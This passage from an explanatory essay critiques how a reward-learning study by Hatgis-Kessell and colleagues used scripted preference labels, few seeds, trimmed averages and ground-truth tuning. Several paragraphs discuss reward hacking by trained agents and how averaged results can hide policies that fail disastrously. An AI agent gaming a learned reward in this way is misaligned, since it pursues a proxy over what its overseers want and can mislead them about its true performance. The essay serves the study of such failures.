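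In Montezuma's Revenge, people also penalized the agent for dying, although the game score does not. Part of the poor result may reflect a difference between their goals and the game score rather than an error. An experimenter who measures only the game score can't easily separate the two.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated their labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which their method also assumes, so the model of human choice was correct by design. They also tested noisier labels in the tomato task. Slightly more noise made no difference, but performance fell when they doubled the noise parameter. With that change, a pair that the script had labeled correctly 90% of the time is labeled correctly only 75% of the time. The extra mistakes were random, so the test doesn't cover mistakes in a consistent direction, like the contractors', which averaging over more labels doesn't remove.

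Their script judged whole runs in three of the tasks. For the insulin task, they cut each run into three segments to save memory, so the script judged each segment by the sum of its rewards. Comparing whole runs was meant to avoid the doubtful assumption that segments can be judged this way.

Scripts can also hide how much work a method would require from people. The repair experiments used 361 comparisons per round in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. People took three to five seconds to compare short robot clips, and at that rate a round of the pandemic task would take five to nine hours. Comparing two complete lockdown policies would surely take longer and might require an epidemiologist. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves call the cost of expert labels on this scale prohibitive.

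### What few runs and a known reward can show

Three runs can reveal a large, consistent difference between methods. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six runs for each of the five main methods, though most of these covered fewer rounds. With nine runs, their repair method did significantly better than every comparison method at some point in all of the four tasks except traffic. The added runs strengthen the comparison between methods, but the tests of retraining and longer training still rely on three seeds.

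Comparing methods by their average results can also miss reward hacking. With nine runs, the researchers dropped the two best and the two worst and averaged the other five. This keeps a few unusual runs from deciding which method is better, but two policies could fail disastrously without changing the result. *Residual Reward Models* also reports averages over the middle half of its runs. Before deploying a policy, designers should look at the worst run and ask people to watch it.

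A known ground-truth reward lets researchers measure reward hacking exactly, over thousands of runs, without burdening human evaluators. It can also influence the experiment in ways that wouldn't be possible in real use. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose settings such as network size and learning rate using comparisons that included runs by a policy trained on the ground truth, which designers working with people would not have.

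The comparison between methods may still be fair, because the researchers tuned the methods that learn a reward from scratch in the same way, and used ground-truth performance to choose the penalties for the methods that stay close to a reference policy. But the absolute results may be better than a real project would achieve. Designers without a ground truth would have to choose all these settings from people's judgements, and collect separate judgements to test the final policy.
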